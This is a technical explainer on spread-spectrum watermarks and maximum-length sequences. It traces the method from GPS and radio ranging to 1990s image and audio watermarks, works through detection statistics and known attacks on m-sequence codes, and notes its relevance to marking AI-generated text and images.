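# Spread-spectrum watermarks and maximum-length sequences for detecting AI-generated text and images

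## How correlating with a known code reveals a hidden signal

A spread-spectrum watermark is a code spread over many small parts of a picture, recording or text, so faintly that it only shows up when the parts are combined. Anyone who has the code can look for it by correlation, which means multiplying the signal by the code, element by element, and adding up the products. The sum is large if the code is present; otherwise the products mostly cancel. Radio engineers developed the technique to get messages through jamming and to measure the distance to spacecraft. Designers of digital watermarks adopted it in the 1990s, and related schemes now mark text and images from AI systems such as Google's Gemini, so that anyone with the right key can recognise them.

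Some of the first image watermarks used maximum-length sequences, a family of codes with unusually clean correlation properties. How much of the radio method works for generated text and images depends on which of its assumptions they can meet. Those assumptions are easiest to see in radio.

### A code below the noise

Hershey (1982), in *Proposed Direct Sequence Spread Spectrum Voice Techniques for the Amateur Radio Service*, a primer from the US Commerce Department, describes one of the two common arrangements. The transmitter has a slow stream of data bits and a much faster stream of code bits, called chips. It adds the two streams modulo two (so that 1 + 1 = 0) and uses the result to control a carrier wave. A 0 leaves the wave alone, and a 1 turns it upside down. If we write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, each chip is +1 or −1, and turning the wave over is multiplication by −1. The code is pseudorandom,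 meaning that it looks like a series of coin tosses but follows a fixed rule, so the receiver can make an identical copy. The technique is called spread spectrum because the chips change so much faster than the data that the transmission occupies a far wider band of frequencies than the message needs, with little power at any one frequency.

The receiver multiplies the incoming signal by its own copy of the code. Each chip of the wanted signal is multiplied by a matching chip, and since (+1) × (+1) and (−1) × (−1) both equal +1, the products add up. The same multiplication scrambles the signs of everything else the antenna picks up, so those products largely cancel. Scholtz (1982), in *Origins of Spread Spectrum Communications*, defines the processing gain of such a system as the factor by which the correlation detector improves the ratio of signal power to interference power. Scholtz also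 explains that the technique appealed to the military because a jammer who cannot predict the next signal format has to spread power over all the possible ones, while the receiver knows the format from the shared pseudorandom sequence.

A Global Positioning System (GPS) receiver can recover a code from a signal much weaker than the surrounding noise. TU Delft's *Lecture 3 GNSS receivers* puts the power of a GPS signal on the ground at about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts and the noise at 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts. The ratio of signal to noise is roughly 1 to 80, and a plot of the raw signal shows only noise. According to Brown's *Detection using Correlation*, a chapter of an online textbook on software radio, each satellite repeats its own code of 1,023 chips every millisecond, and correlating over L chips multiplies the power ratio by L. Correlating over one code period therefore raises the ratio to about 12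 to 1.

Brown tried this on ten milliseconds of a real recording. The program slid each of 32 satellite codes along the recording, trying every delay within the millisecond at 21 small frequency offsets, since a satellite's motion shifts the frequency of its signal. For six of the codes, the correlation power peaked at 28 to 44 times its average. For the other 26, the highest value was only three to eight times the average, which is what noise alone tends to produce when a program keeps the largest of 84,000 results.

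The position of the peak carries information too. In 1961 JPL, the American laboratory that runs many of NASA's space probes, described a ranging system in which the transmitter sends a long pseudorandom code to a spacecraft, the spacecraft returns it, and a receiver on Earth correlates the echo with a local copy. The delay at which the two match gives the distance. Shen, Lim and Zhou (2024), in *Identity-enabled CDMA LiDAR for massively parallel ranging with a single-element receiver*, did much the same with lasers, over a few metres instead of millions of kilometres. They gave each of 40 laser channels its own code and recovered 40 separate distances from a single light detector's mixed signal, to within about 26 centimetres. (They recorded the channels one after another and added them up in software. Only a smaller test, with two lasers, was truly simultaneous.)

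The correlation peak is narrow. According to the European Space Agency, the receiver gets only noise when its local copy and the incoming code are more than one chip apart. A GPS chip lasts just under a microsecond, in which light travels about 293 metres. Ranging needs this sharpness, but it also means that a watermark detector that aligns the code one chip off will miss even a strong mark.

### Building a maximum-length sequence by hand

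A good code matches itself strongly when aligned and hardly at all otherwise. A very small machine called a *linear feedback shift register* can produce one. It is a row of cells, each holding one bit. At every tick, the bits move along one place, the bit at one end becomes the output, and a new bit enters at the other end. The new bit is the sum, modulo two, of certain bits already in the row.

Take three cells and the rule

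s[n+3] = s[n+1] + s[n] (mod 2),

so that each new bit is the sum of the bits two and three places before it. Start with 1, 0, 0. The fourth bit is 0 + 1 = 1. The fifth is 0 + 0 = 0, the sixth 1 + 0 = 1, the seventh 0 + 1 = 1. Carrying on gives 1, 0, 0, which is where we began, so the output is 1001011 over and over.

During those seven ticks the three cells hold 100, 001, 010, 101, 011, 111 and 110, which are all the three-bit patterns except 000. The cycle cannot include 000, because a register full of zeros would produce only zeros from then on. Seven is therefore the longest cycle that any such three-cell register can have, and for m cells the limit is 2^m − 1. A sequence that reaches this limit is called a maximum-length sequence, or m-sequence. A register with twenty cells can produce an m-sequence of 1,048,575 bits.

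Only some choices of feedback take a register through every nonzero pattern before it repeats. In Hershey's five-cell example, adding the bits three and five places back produces all 31 patterns, while adding the bits four and five places back repeats after 21. The feedback rule has to correspond to what algebraists call a primitive polynomial. Hershey cites published tables that list a suitable one for every register of up to 168 cells, so there is no need to search by trial and error.

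Now turn the bits into chips, writing 0 as +1 and 1 as −1. The sequence 1001011 becomes −1, +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1. To find its *periodic autocorrelation*, multiply it by a delayed copy of itself, letting the chips that fall off one end come back in at the other, and add the seven products. A product is +1 where the two copies agree and −1 where they differ, so the score is simply agreements minus disagreements. One can count it on the original bits:

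| Delay | Delayed copy | Agreements | Disagreements | Score | Original plus copy (mod 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1001011 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0000000 |
| 1 | 1100101 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0101110, the delay-5 copy |
| 2 | 1110010 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0111001, the delay-3 copy |
| 3 | 0111001 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1110010, the delay-2 copy |
| 4 | 1011100 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0010111, the delay-6 copy |
| 5 | 0101110 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1100101, the delay-1 copy |
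| 6 | 0010111 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1011100, the delay-4 copy |

The score is 7 when the copies line up and −1 at every other delay. The last column shows why. Adding two bits modulo two gives 1 exactly when they differ, so the number of ones in the sum is the number of disagreements. When the copies don't line up, their sum is the same sequence at some other delay, which always has four ones and three zeros. That means four disagreements and three agreements, for a score of −1.

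The argument works for any m-sequence. Both copies follow the same feedback rule, and because the rule consists only of additions, their sum follows it too. The sum cannot be all zeros, since the two copies differ somewhere, so it starts with a non-zero pattern of m bits. The m-sequence contains every such pattern once per cycle, so the sum is the same m-sequence started at a different point. One period of length N = 2^m − 1 contains 2^(m−1) ones and one fewer zeros. Each one in the sum marks a place where the copies disagree, so any two different shifts disagree in one more place than they agree, and the score is −1. At zero delay it is N. *Pseudo-random sequences and arrays* (MacWilliams and Sloane, 1976) gives the same result divided by N, as 1 and −1/N, and describes two-dimensional arrays with the same property, which are suited to images.

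Wolfram notes in *A New Kind of Science* that for a sequence of real coin tosses, the score at a wrong shift is zero only on average. At any particular wrong shift, the score misses zero by roughly √N, or about 32 for 1,023 chips. The m-sequence scores −1 at every wrong shift. The failed five-cell register falls in between. Its output, converted to ±1, scores 1, −3 or −7 at the wrong shifts, against a peak of 21.

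The clean result needs the full period, wrapped round. GPS satellites repeat their codes without a pause, so a receiver that takes in one period's worth of signal always gets a complete cycle, wherever it starts. But suppose that the code comes once, with nothing on either side, and the detector compares only the overlapping parts. For 1001011 the scores at delays 1 to 6 are then −2, −1, 2, −3, 0 and 1. Hershey tried the 63-chip case, looking for the starting point that kept the largest such score as small as possible, and could get it no lower than 6. That is a little under √63, so without the wrap-around an m-sequence does hardly better than coin tosses. (It also makes a poor secret, because a short stretch of it is enough to work out the rest.)

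### Correlation as a test for a watermark

In radio, noise comes from the receiver and the surroundings, but in a watermarked picture most of the noise is the picture itself. The *host* (the image, sound or text that carries the mark) is many times stronger than the mark, and the detector usually has no unmarked original to subtract. Detecting a mark without the original is called *blind detection*.

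Let x be a list of N pixel brightnesses, with the average brightness already subtracted, and let σ be their standard deviation, the typical size of a pixel's departure from the average. Let w be the code, N chips of ±1. The embedder multiplies the code by a small strength α and adds it to the picture. A detector that receives some picture y then has to decide between two possibilities:

- no watermark, y = x;
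- watermark, y = x + αw.

It computes the correlation score c, here the average of the products:

c = (1/N) × Σ yᵢwᵢ.

If the watermark is present, each product is (xᵢ + αwᵢ)wᵢ = xᵢwᵢ + α, because wᵢ² = 1. Averaging gives

c = α + (1/N) × Σ xᵢwᵢ.

The mark contributes exactly α. The remaining sum comes from the host image and is present even if the image is unmarked. If the pixel values are roughly independent of each other and of the code, each xᵢwᵢ has mean zero and variance σ². Variances of independent terms add, so the sum of N terms has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves a variance of σ²/N and a standard deviation of σ/√N.

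So c has a mean of 0 without the mark and α with it, and either way it wanders by about σ/√N. The *z-score* expresses a result in units of that wandering, as the number of standard deviations above what unmarked content gives on average. The z-score to expect from a marked picture is

z = α√N/σ.

Suppose the mark moves each pixel up or down by one grey level out of 256 (α = 1), and the picture's own brightness varies with σ = 10. With a code of N = 1,023 chips, the host noise in the score is 10/√1,023, or about 0.31, so the mark stands about 3.2 standard deviations above it (z ≈ 3.2). With N = 65,535, the length of the m-sequence from a 16-cell register, the host noise falls to 0.039 and z rises to about 25.6. A 256 by 256 picture has 65,536 pixels, enough to hold the longer code. Nobody would notice a change of one grey level at any of those pixels, but summing over all of them makes the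 mark unmistakable, at least in theory.

Squaring the formula gives z² = N × (α²/σ²), the power of the mark relative to the host, multiplied by the number of chips. This multiplication is the radio engineer's processing gain again. In this example the power ratio is 1 to 100. *Modelling the False Alarm and Missed Detection Rate for Electronic Watermarks* (Linnartz, Kalker and Depovere, 1998) expresses the error rates of an image watermark in terms of the same ratio, with watermark energy measured against the variance of the image's brightness. Because z grows with the square root of N, halving the strength of the mark means needing four times as many pixels for the same z.

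Subtracting the average brightness matters more for short codes than for long ones. An m-sequence has one more −1 than it has +1s, so a uniform brightness of 128 adds −128/N to the score. This offset is −0.125 for 1,023 chips, which cancels an eighth of the signal, but it is negligible for 65,535 chips.

The formula also shows that the m-sequence's perfect side values help little here. With a random code, a misaligned mark would leave a residue of about α/√N in the score, but the host image leaves σ/√N with any code, which is ten times as much in this example. Later designers could therefore switch to random Gaussian numbers without losing much.

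### Thresholds and the two ways of being wrong

The detector compares the score with a *threshold* and outputs yes if the score is at or above it, and no otherwise. A *false positive* is a yes for content that the system never marked, and the false positive rate is the fraction of unmarked items that get a yes. A *missed detection* is a no for content that carries the mark.

Hershey illustrates the trade-off with a small experiment. A 16-bit code word sits inside a stream of random bits, and a detector slides along the stream, scoring each position by agreements minus disagreements. If the word arrives intact, the score at the correct position is 16. With one bit wrong it is 14, and any threshold above 8 and up to 14 finds only the word. In another run, four bits were wrong and the score at the correct position fell to 8. A chance resemblance elsewhere in the stream also scored 8, so no threshold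 could have isolated the true position. Hershey's remedies are a longer code word and a shorter search, since each additional position the detector tries is another chance for a false match.

For long codes one can calculate the rates instead of waiting for accidents. A sum of many roughly independent terms follows the normal distribution, the bell curve, and Brown gives the formulas for that case. Write Q(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. With a threshold of T standard deviations, the false positive rate is Q(T) and the probability of catching a genuine mark is Q(T − z). The usual recipe, known as the Neyman–Pearson approach, is to decide first how many false positives one can live with, set T accordingly, and accept whatever detection rate follows. Here is what that yields for the two codes above:

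| Threshold T | False positives, one in | Marks missed, N = 1,023 (z = 3.2) | Marks missed, N = 65,535 (z = 25.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | 12% | practically none |
| 3 | 740 | 42% | practically none |
| 4 | 32,000 | 79% | practically none |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 96% | practically none |
| 6 | 1 billion | over 99% | practically none |

The shorter code is nearly useless. With a z of 3.2, a threshold strict enough for serious use would miss most of the marks, even though a single result that high would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. How strict the threshold must be depends on how much material is checked. At T = 4, a service that checks a million unmarked pictures still wrongly flags about 32 of them. Holding false positives to one in a million while missing only one mark in a hundred requires a z of about 7.1. At the same strength and σ, that takes about 5,000 pixels,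 a patch about 71 pixels square. A watermark needs extra pixels beyond that because compression, resizing and deliberate attacks all reduce z.

### What upsets the calculation

Taken literally, the bell curve gives a false positive rate of around 10⁻¹⁴⁴ for the entry at z = 25.6. That figure is not credible, because it assumes an idealised host, and real hosts depart from the ideal long before the odds become that small.

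The derivation assumed that the products xᵢwᵢ are independent, but neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. A code that flips sign unpredictably from pixel to pixel largely removes this correlation, because it turns a run of similar values into an unpredictable mix of positive and negative ones. Suppose instead that each chip covers a block of four pixels, perhaps to help the code survive compression. If the four pixels in a block are nearly equal, they amount to one observation, so there are N/4 independent terms where the formula counts N. The true standard deviation is then twice the calculated one. A detector set to T = 4 is really working at T = 2, and its false positive rate is 1 in 44 instead of 1 in 32,000. Linnartz and colleagues reported, as one of their counterintuitive results, that reliability depends significantly on the spatial correlation within the watermark.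 The practical solution is to measure the spread of scores on a large collection of unmarked material and to trust the formula only as far as those measurements support it.

Misalignment removes the correlation peak but leaves the host noise unchanged. If a marked picture is shifted by one chip, with wrap-around, every pixel still carries its full grey level of watermark, but the mark's contribution to the score drops from α to −α/N. With 1,023 chips, the expected z falls from 3.2 to almost zero. An insertion or deletion halfway along reduces the contribution to about α/2, because the chips before the break still line up and those after it do not, so z falls to 1.6. Cropping causes this kind of misalignment in images, and a single added word can cause it in text.

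Radio engineers have the same problem, which they call synchronisation. According to a standard textbook by Dixon, which Hershey quotes, "more time, effort, and money" had gone into it than into any other part of spread-spectrum systems. The basic remedy is the sliding correlator. In Hershey's example, the receiver's copy of a 63-chip m-sequence starts four chips out of line. The receiver compares six bits, finds disagreements, delays its copy by one chip and tries the next six. On the fifth attempt all six agree. Random data would pass this six-bit test once in 64 tries, so a real system compares many more bits. The method works because radio misalignment is mostly one unknown number, the delay, though in GPS there is also a frequency offset. Cropping, rotating and resizing a picture introduces several unknowns, and rewriting a paragraph may introduce a new one at every edit.

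### Where a text has room for a code

In text, the host noise comes from the random choices a language model makes as it writes, and a watermark is hidden in those choices instead of in grey levels. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. After "The soup was", it might give "hot" 0.40, "cold" 0.25 and "delicious" 0.10, with thousands of others sharing the remainder. The software then draws one at random. This is like laying the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and picking a random point. The point 0.53 falls between 0.40 and 0.65, so the next token is "cold". The model adds it to the text and computes new probabilities. Another random number would have given a different sentence that was just as natural. The watermark's designer can use a secret key to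 generate the "random" numbers, or to raise the probabilities of some tokens slightly. A detector with the same key can later add up, token by token, how well the choices in a text agree with the code. The room for a watermark varies from token to token. After "The capital of France is", a model may give "Paris" a probability of 0.99, so nearly every random number leads to the same word. The usual measure of how much choice remains is *entropy*, and where it is close to zero there is hardly any room for a code.

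## Image watermarks made from maximum-length sequences, 1993 to 1996

In their 1993 paper "Electronic Water Mark", Tirkel, van Schyndel, Osborne and three colleagues, a group based around Monash University in Australia, proposed hiding a spread-spectrum code in a still picture. *Multimedia Watermarking Techniques* (Hartung and Kutter, 1999) credits the group with coining the term, though the idea of marking digital images had come up independently in 1990.

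In the group's next paper, *A digital watermark*, van Schyndel, Tirkel and Osborne (1994) took a standard 512 by 512 greyscale picture and considered either replacing the lowest bit of each pixel with a code or adding the code to the pixel values. They intended the watermarks for copyright enforcement, image tagging and protection against counterfeits. In both cases the code was an m-sequence, according to the summary in Anderson and Petitcolas's annotated bibliography, *Information Hiding* (1999).

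### Replacing the last bit, or adding to the pixel

An eight-bit greyscale image stores each pixel as a number from 0 to 255. Overwriting the last bit with a chip of the code changes the pixel by at most one grey level. To decode the mark, a program reads the last bits and compares them with the code. It does not use the other seven bits, which hold nearly all of the picture, so there is almost no host noise. In many photographs the last bits look much like coin tosses. Written as ±1, they have a standard deviation of 1, and a row of 512 marked pixels gives z = √512, or about 22.6.

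This mark is easy to read but also easy to destroy. Anyone can replace the last bits with random ones without visibly changing the picture. JPEG compression does similar damage, because at ordinary settings it changes most pixels by at least one level. Van Schyndel and colleagues thought both of their methods might be compatible with JPEG, but that seems optimistic for this one.

Adding the code to the image is the method analysed in the previous section. Each pixel goes up or down by one level, and the detector correlates the image with the code. Scrambling the last bits barely weakens this mark. Adding 1 and subtracting 1 both flip the last bit, so that bit alone does not show which happened. The information is in the pixel's whole value and can be detected only by summing over many pixels. Van Schyndel and colleagues accordingly describe the added mark as harder to decode and therefore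 more secure.

They also point out that adding the mark to the image lets it survive some image processing, such as averaging. Averaging a marked picture with an unmarked one leaves the mark at half strength. Averaging each pixel with its right-hand neighbour also halves the score, because the pixel's own chip keeps half its weight and the neighbour's chip, which comes from the same code shifted by one place, contributes almost nothing.

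*A Watermark for Digital Images* (Wolfgang and Delp, 2001) describes how the Australian scheme laid out the code. Each row of the picture carried a copy of a 512-chip sequence, and the embedder encoded the message in the *phase*, meaning how far it shifted each copy round. With 512 possible shifts, a row could hold nine bits. The detector slid the code along the row, and the position of the correlation peak gave the message.

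An m-sequence from a nine-cell register has 511 chips, so the designers added a 0 to its longest run of zeros to make 512. This makes the correlation slightly less than perfect. Adding a 0 in the same way to the seven-bit example 1001011 gives 10001011, whose correlation with itself is 8 when aligned and 0, 0, −4, 0, −4, 0 and 0 at the other shifts.

A more serious problem is that one row is short. With a mark of one grey level and a host standard deviation of 10, the true peak from 512 chips has z ≈ 2.3, while the largest of 512 chance scores is typically about 3, so the true peak would usually not be the highest. The detector therefore filtered the correlation before looking for a peak. Filtering can help a great deal because brightness tends to change slowly along a row, while the code changes fast. If filtering cut the host's standard deviation to 2 and left the mark intact, z would rise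 to about 11.

### A mark that shows where a picture has changed

Wolfgang and Delp, who first presented their work in 1996, extended the idea to two dimensions. They took the 65,535 chips of a 16-cell register, appended one 0, and arranged the result row by row in a block of 256 by 256. Six such blocks covered a test picture of 768 by 512 pixels. The extra 0 makes the numbers of +1s and −1s exactly equal, so a uniform brightness adds nothing to the score. (The drawback, which they mention, is that a forger can brighten a whole block evenly without affecting it.)

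They wanted to detect tampering, and their test was different from the correlation tests described so far. Let yᵢ be the pixels of a block as the owner marked it, zᵢ the pixels of the same block in a copy that someone may have altered, and wᵢ the code. The test computes

δ = Σ yᵢwᵢ − Σ zᵢwᵢ = Σ (yᵢ − zᵢ)wᵢ.

Unchanged pixels cancel out, and so does their host noise. If δ exceeds a threshold, the block fails the test. The owner has to keep the original score of every block, so detection is not fully blind, but storing one number per block takes far less space than storing a second copy of the image.

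Wolfgang and Delp then blurred an 81 by 160 pixel area of a block, replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 square around it. This filter leaves each pixel's own chip with one ninth of its weight, and the eight neighbouring chips contribute almost nothing on average. The 12,960 pixels should therefore lose eight ninths of the mark, making δ about 11,520. They measured 11,562. For a much smaller area of 220 pixels, the predicted δ is 196, and they measured 201. The simple theory fits these results well, but with larger filters δ for the small area reached 351, more than the 220 that losing the whole mark could explain, presumably because the filter had also changed the host.

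A block of 256 by 256 pixels locates damage only roughly, so they made a finer version with 6,144 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. JPEG compression made δ vary so much between these blocks that an untampered picture would have failed at even the most generous threshold. They therefore took the reference scores from the picture after compression and looked only for later changes.

To test this, they moved randomly chosen pixels up or down by one grey level. With one pixel in a hundred altered, a block of 64 pixels has 0.64 altered pixels on average. Each moves δ by +1 or −1, so the mean of δ² should be 0.64, and they found 0.62. A single altered pixel in a block always changes δ, but two cancel half the time, so the test misses some changes. It is still sensitive enough to detect tampering. A watermark meant to identify where a picture came from has to survive such edits.

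### Using the peak to find a place in a recording

In the same year, Boney, Tewfik and Hamdy applied m-sequences to sound in *Digital Watermarks for Audio Signals*. They filtered the code so that it was too quiet at each pitch to hear over the music, then made it quieter wherever the music was quiet. Without the second adjustment, the mark could become audible just before a sharp sound such as a castanet click. Eight listeners compared marked and unmarked versions of four pieces and heard no difference.

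They chose an m-sequence partly because it is "self-clocking". Suppose a 1,023-chip code repeats throughout a recording, and someone cuts off the beginning so that the clip starts 400 chips into a cycle. As with a GPS signal, the next 1,023 chips still make up a complete cycle, so a detector that tries every rotation finds a single peak, at 400, and is synchronised from then on. It can't tell how many whole cycles are missing, but it doesn't need that number to synchronise.

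Boney and colleagues give this as a design reason and report no test with cropped recordings. Their detector also used the original, subtracting a compressed copy of it from the suspect recording and correlating the remainder with the mark. With most of the music removed, it detected the mark in all or nearly all trials after MP3 compression and added noise, with almost no false alarms. Someone with the original could also find a cut by comparing the two recordings directly, so self-clocking would be most useful to a blind detector, which has to find the mark with the host at full strength.

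### The price of searching

At a threshold of 3.2 standard deviations, a single test on unmarked material gives a false positive about 7 times in 10,000. A detector that tries all 1,023 shifts of a code will therefore find an average of about 0.7 false peaks per unmarked picture (1,023 × 0.0007). If the tests are roughly independent, about half of all unmarked pictures will contain at least one false peak.

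To keep the overall rate at one in a million, each of the 1,023 tests may err only about once in a billion, which means a threshold of about 6.0 instead of 4.75. That would be fatal for the example of 1,023 pixels in the previous section, where a genuine mark has an expected z of 3.2. Only one such mark in 400 would reach 6.0. For a larger picture the price is modest:

| Alignments tried | Threshold for one false positive in a million pictures | Pixels needed to catch 99% of marks (α = 1, σ = 10) |
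|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 5,000 |
| 1,023 (every shift of a ten-cell m-sequence) | 6.0 | 6,900 |
| 262,144 (every horizontal and vertical shift of a 512 by 512 picture) | 6.8 | 8,400 |

Multiplying the number of tests by 250,000 raises the number of pixels needed by only about two thirds, because the tail of the bell curve falls so steeply. The formula is least reliable this far out in the tail, so a designer should also run the whole search on many unmarked pictures and record the largest score from each.

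### Why an m-sequence makes a poor secret

The simple rule that makes an m-sequence easy to generate also makes it easy to reconstruct. Suppose an attacker has seen the bits 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and knows that they come from a three-cell register. The rule must have the form

s[n+3] = a·s[n+2] + b·s[n+1] + c·s[n] (mod 2),

where a, b and c are each 0 or 1. The fourth bit gives 1 = a·0 + b·0 + c·1, so c = 1. The fifth gives 0 = a·1 + b·0 + c·0, so a = 0. The sixth gives 1 = a·0 + b·1 + c·0, so b = 1. This is the rule from the previous section, and it yields every later bit. In general, m unknown coefficients take m equations, and 2m consecutive bits supply them.

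The Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, from the late 1960s, recovers the feedback rule quickly and without knowing the register length m beforehand. It reads the bits one at a time, keeps the shortest register that produces all the bits read so far, and revises the feedback rule whenever the next bit doesn't fit. Thirty-two error-free chips are enough to recover all 65,535 chips of Wolfgang and Delp's large block.

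An attacker doesn't need the algorithm when the register is short. There are only 60 m-sequences with m = 10, and counting every shift of each gives 60 × 1,023 = 61,380 possible codes. A laptop can correlate a picture with all of them in seconds.

Noise is an obstacle to Berlekamp–Massey because the algorithm assumes every bit is correct. If the sixth bit in the example is wrong and the attacker sees 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, the equations give b = 0 and a rule that repeats 100 forever. In a watermarked picture, the attacker has to guess the chips, so some may be wrong. Anderson and Petitcolas summarise an attack by Holliman, Memon and Yeung that guesses each chip by comparing a pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The attacker guesses +1 if the pixel is brighter and −1 otherwise.

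Suppose that the neighbours predict a pixel to within about three grey levels. Each guess at a chip is then right about 63% of the time, and 20 guesses in a row are all right about once in 10,000 tries. A 256 by 256 picture filled with a repeating 1,023-chip code has about 65,000 runs of 20 pixels, so around six of them should be guessed correctly by chance. The attacker can run the algorithm on every run and check each resulting register by correlating its output with the whole picture. With a 16-cell register, a run of 32 correct guesses occurs about once in 2.5 million tries, and longer registers soon make guessing impractical.

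But pictures also contain flat areas. Where a plain background has a brightness of exactly 200, the marked pixels have values of 199 and 201, so an attacker can read the code directly from them. Noise doesn't protect a short register from an exhaustive search either, because the attacker can correlate over the whole picture, just as the owner does.

Wolfgang and Delp knew about the 2m-bit weakness. Their finer version used a 96-cell register and skipped 32 bits after every 64 chips placed in a block, so that nobody would see 192 consecutive bits. The gaps do not fully prevent this attack, because every 96th bit of such a sequence also follows a linear rule with at most 96 terms. An attacker who could read the top-left chip of 192 successive blocks could therefore work out the top-left chip of all the others, and then do the same for the remaining 63 positions.

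### When one code is not enough

A picture agency might want a different code for each customer, and Boney and colleagues wanted to mark a piece of music for several composers at once. Shifted copies of a single m-sequence could serve as the different codes, as long as anyone checking for them knew where the original picture or recording began. Cropping a picture moves its starting point, so one customer's code could be mistaken for another's.

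Using different m-sequences of the same length avoids this problem, but there are few of them. Although each has almost no correlation with shifted copies of itself, two different ones can correlate strongly. For sequences of 1,023 chips, the worst pair reaches a correlation of 383 at some shift, more than a third of a full peak.

Robert Gold and Tadao Kasami devised larger families of codes in the 1960s. Gold codes combine two m-sequences whose mutual correlation is known to be small, adding them modulo two once for each relative shift. Two m-sequences of 1,023 chips give 1,023 new codes, plus the two originals. A Kasami code combines an m-sequence with a much shorter one, which has 31 chips when the long one has 1,023, or with both a short one and a second long one.

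| Family (1,023 chips) | Number of codes | Largest correlation between two different codes |
|---|---|---|
| m-sequences | 60 | 383 |
| Gold codes | 1,025 | 65 |
| Kasami codes, small set | 32 | 33 |
| Kasami codes, large set | 32,800 | 65 |
| Random codes | practically unlimited | typically 32 at one shift, usually over 100 at the worst of 1,023 |

The 1,023-chip codes that GPS satellites broadcast are Gold codes, because a receiver picks up many satellites at once and has to tell them apart. Both families are linear, since they are sums of shift-register outputs, although Wolfgang and Delp recommend them as non-linear codes that would remove the weakness to 2m known bits. A single 20-cell register can produce any of the Gold codes in the table, so an attacker needs 40 clean chips instead of 20. Keeping a code secret requires a cryptographic generator with a long key.

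### What the perfect correlation is worth in a picture

All these families keep stray correlations small, which can determine whether a radio receiver works. In a picture this usually matters much less, because the host noise is much larger than the stray correlations. In the earlier example with 1,023 chips, a misaligned random code adds about ±32 to the sum and the host adds about ±320. The squares of independent errors add, so the random code raises the total noise from 320 to √(320² + 32²), or about 321.6, an increase of half a percent.

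The Gold codes' value of 65 is also small compared with 320. Only the worst pair of m-sequences, at 383, would cause a problem, and choosing a code at random avoids it almost entirely. Random chips also provide as many codes as a designer needs.

Clean correlation becomes valuable again when the host image is suppressed, either by subtracting the original or by spreading each chip over many pixels. Delaigle, De Vleeschouwer and Macq (1998), in *Watermarking algorithm based on a human visual model*, used an m-sequence of only 31 chips, each covering a rectangle of 256 pixels. A 512 by 512 picture held 33 such sequences, and the shift of each carried nearly five bits, for a total of 163. For each sequence, their decoder must identify the correct shift among 31. With an m-sequence, the wrong shifts score −1 against a peak of 31, but with random chips their scores would typically differ from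 zero by about 5.6, or 18% of the peak. Averaging over 256 independent pixels would reduce a host standard deviation of 10 to about 0.6, less than the strength of a one-level chip. Neighbouring pixels in real images are too similar for averaging to help that much, but it may still weaken the host enough for these errors to matter. Mayer, Silvério and Bermudez likewise found that pseudorandom generation, which many designers assume is good enough, falls short when the code covers only a fraction of the image.

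## The spread-spectrum watermark of Cox and colleagues, and the attacks on it

*Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia* (Cox, Kilian and colleagues, 1997) puts the watermark into the strongest frequencies of a picture, rather than into its pixels as in the previous section. The watermark is a series of random numbers from a normal distribution instead of an m-sequence. The detector compares the suspect picture with the unmarked original, so it is not blind.

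### Marking the largest coefficients

The *discrete cosine transform* (DCT) rewrites a picture as a sum of fixed wave patterns. The first pattern is a uniform grey, and the others range from one broad change from light to dark to ripples as fine as the pixels. Each pattern's coefficient is the amount of that pattern in the picture. For just two pixels, a and b, the coefficients are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, so brightnesses of 104 and 100 become 144.2 and 2.8. Most of the power in a photograph is likewise in a small share of the coefficients, mainly those of the broad patterns. The transform is reversible, so a program can alter some coefficients and convert the result back into pixels.

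To mark a picture, Cox and colleagues took the DCT of the whole image and picked the 1,000 coefficients of largest magnitude, leaving out the uniform grey. Call these v₁ to v₁₀₀₀. The code was a list of 1,000 random numbers x₁ to x₁₀₀₀ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The embedder replaced each coefficient by

v′ᵢ = vᵢ(1 + αxᵢ),

with α = 0.1, and converted back. A coefficient of 500 paired with x = 0.8 becomes 540, and a coefficient of 50 paired with the same number becomes 54. Every pixel changes a little, because each wave pattern covers the whole picture.

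The change is proportional to the coefficient because a strong pattern hides a larger change than a faint one. On average the mark has α², or one hundredth, of the power of the coefficients that carry it. That is about as strong as an invisible mark can be, according to a rule of thumb in *Power-Spectrum Condition for Energy-Efficient Watermarking* (Su and Girod, 2002).

A watermark is harder to remove if it is placed in the large coefficients, which carry the most conspicuous parts of a picture. Compression programs discard the small coefficients first, because their loss is hard to see, and a mark hidden there is lost with them. Disturbing the large coefficients enough to ruin the mark also damages the picture. Some designers disagreed at the time, and Su and Girod list several designs from the late 1990s that used middle or high frequencies, where the eye is less sensitive.

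### The similarity score

The detector takes the DCT of the suspect picture, subtracts the original's coefficients and divides out the scaling:

x*ᵢ = (v*ᵢ − vᵢ)/(αvᵢ).

If the coefficient that left as 540 comes back as 537, then x* is 0.74 instead of 0.8. The detector compares the recovered list with the code by computing

sim = Σ xᵢx*ᵢ / √(Σ x*ᵢ²).

Suppose the suspect picture has nothing to do with the code. We can then treat the recovered numbers x*ᵢ as fixed and the xᵢ as random draws. Each product xᵢx*ᵢ is normal with variance x*ᵢ², so the sum is normal with variance Σ x*ᵢ², and dividing it by its standard deviation gives a standard normal variable. The score is therefore a z-score, and a score of 6 or more comes up by chance about once in a billion tries. Unlike the bell curve for a blind detector, this one requires no assumptions about the pictures being compared except that the code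 is independent of them, because all the randomness comes from drawing the code.

If the mark comes back perfectly, x*ᵢ = xᵢ and the score is √(Σ xᵢ²), which is about √1,000, or 31.6. Cox and colleagues got 32.0 from a marked 256 by 256 photograph of a couple in Bavarian dress. They also scored the picture against 1,000 random codes, only one of which was the right one, and that code stood far above the rest. (The largest of 999 chance scores is typically a little over 3.) Then they damaged the picture in various ways:

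| Treatment of the marked picture | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0 |
| JPEG compression at 10% quality | 22.8 |
| JPEG compression at 5% quality | 13.9 |
| Shrinking to half the width and height, then enlarging | 13.4 |
| Cropping to the central quarter | 14.6 |
| Cropping, then JPEG at 10% quality | 10.6 |
| Dithering to black and white dots | 5.2 (10.5 after correction) |
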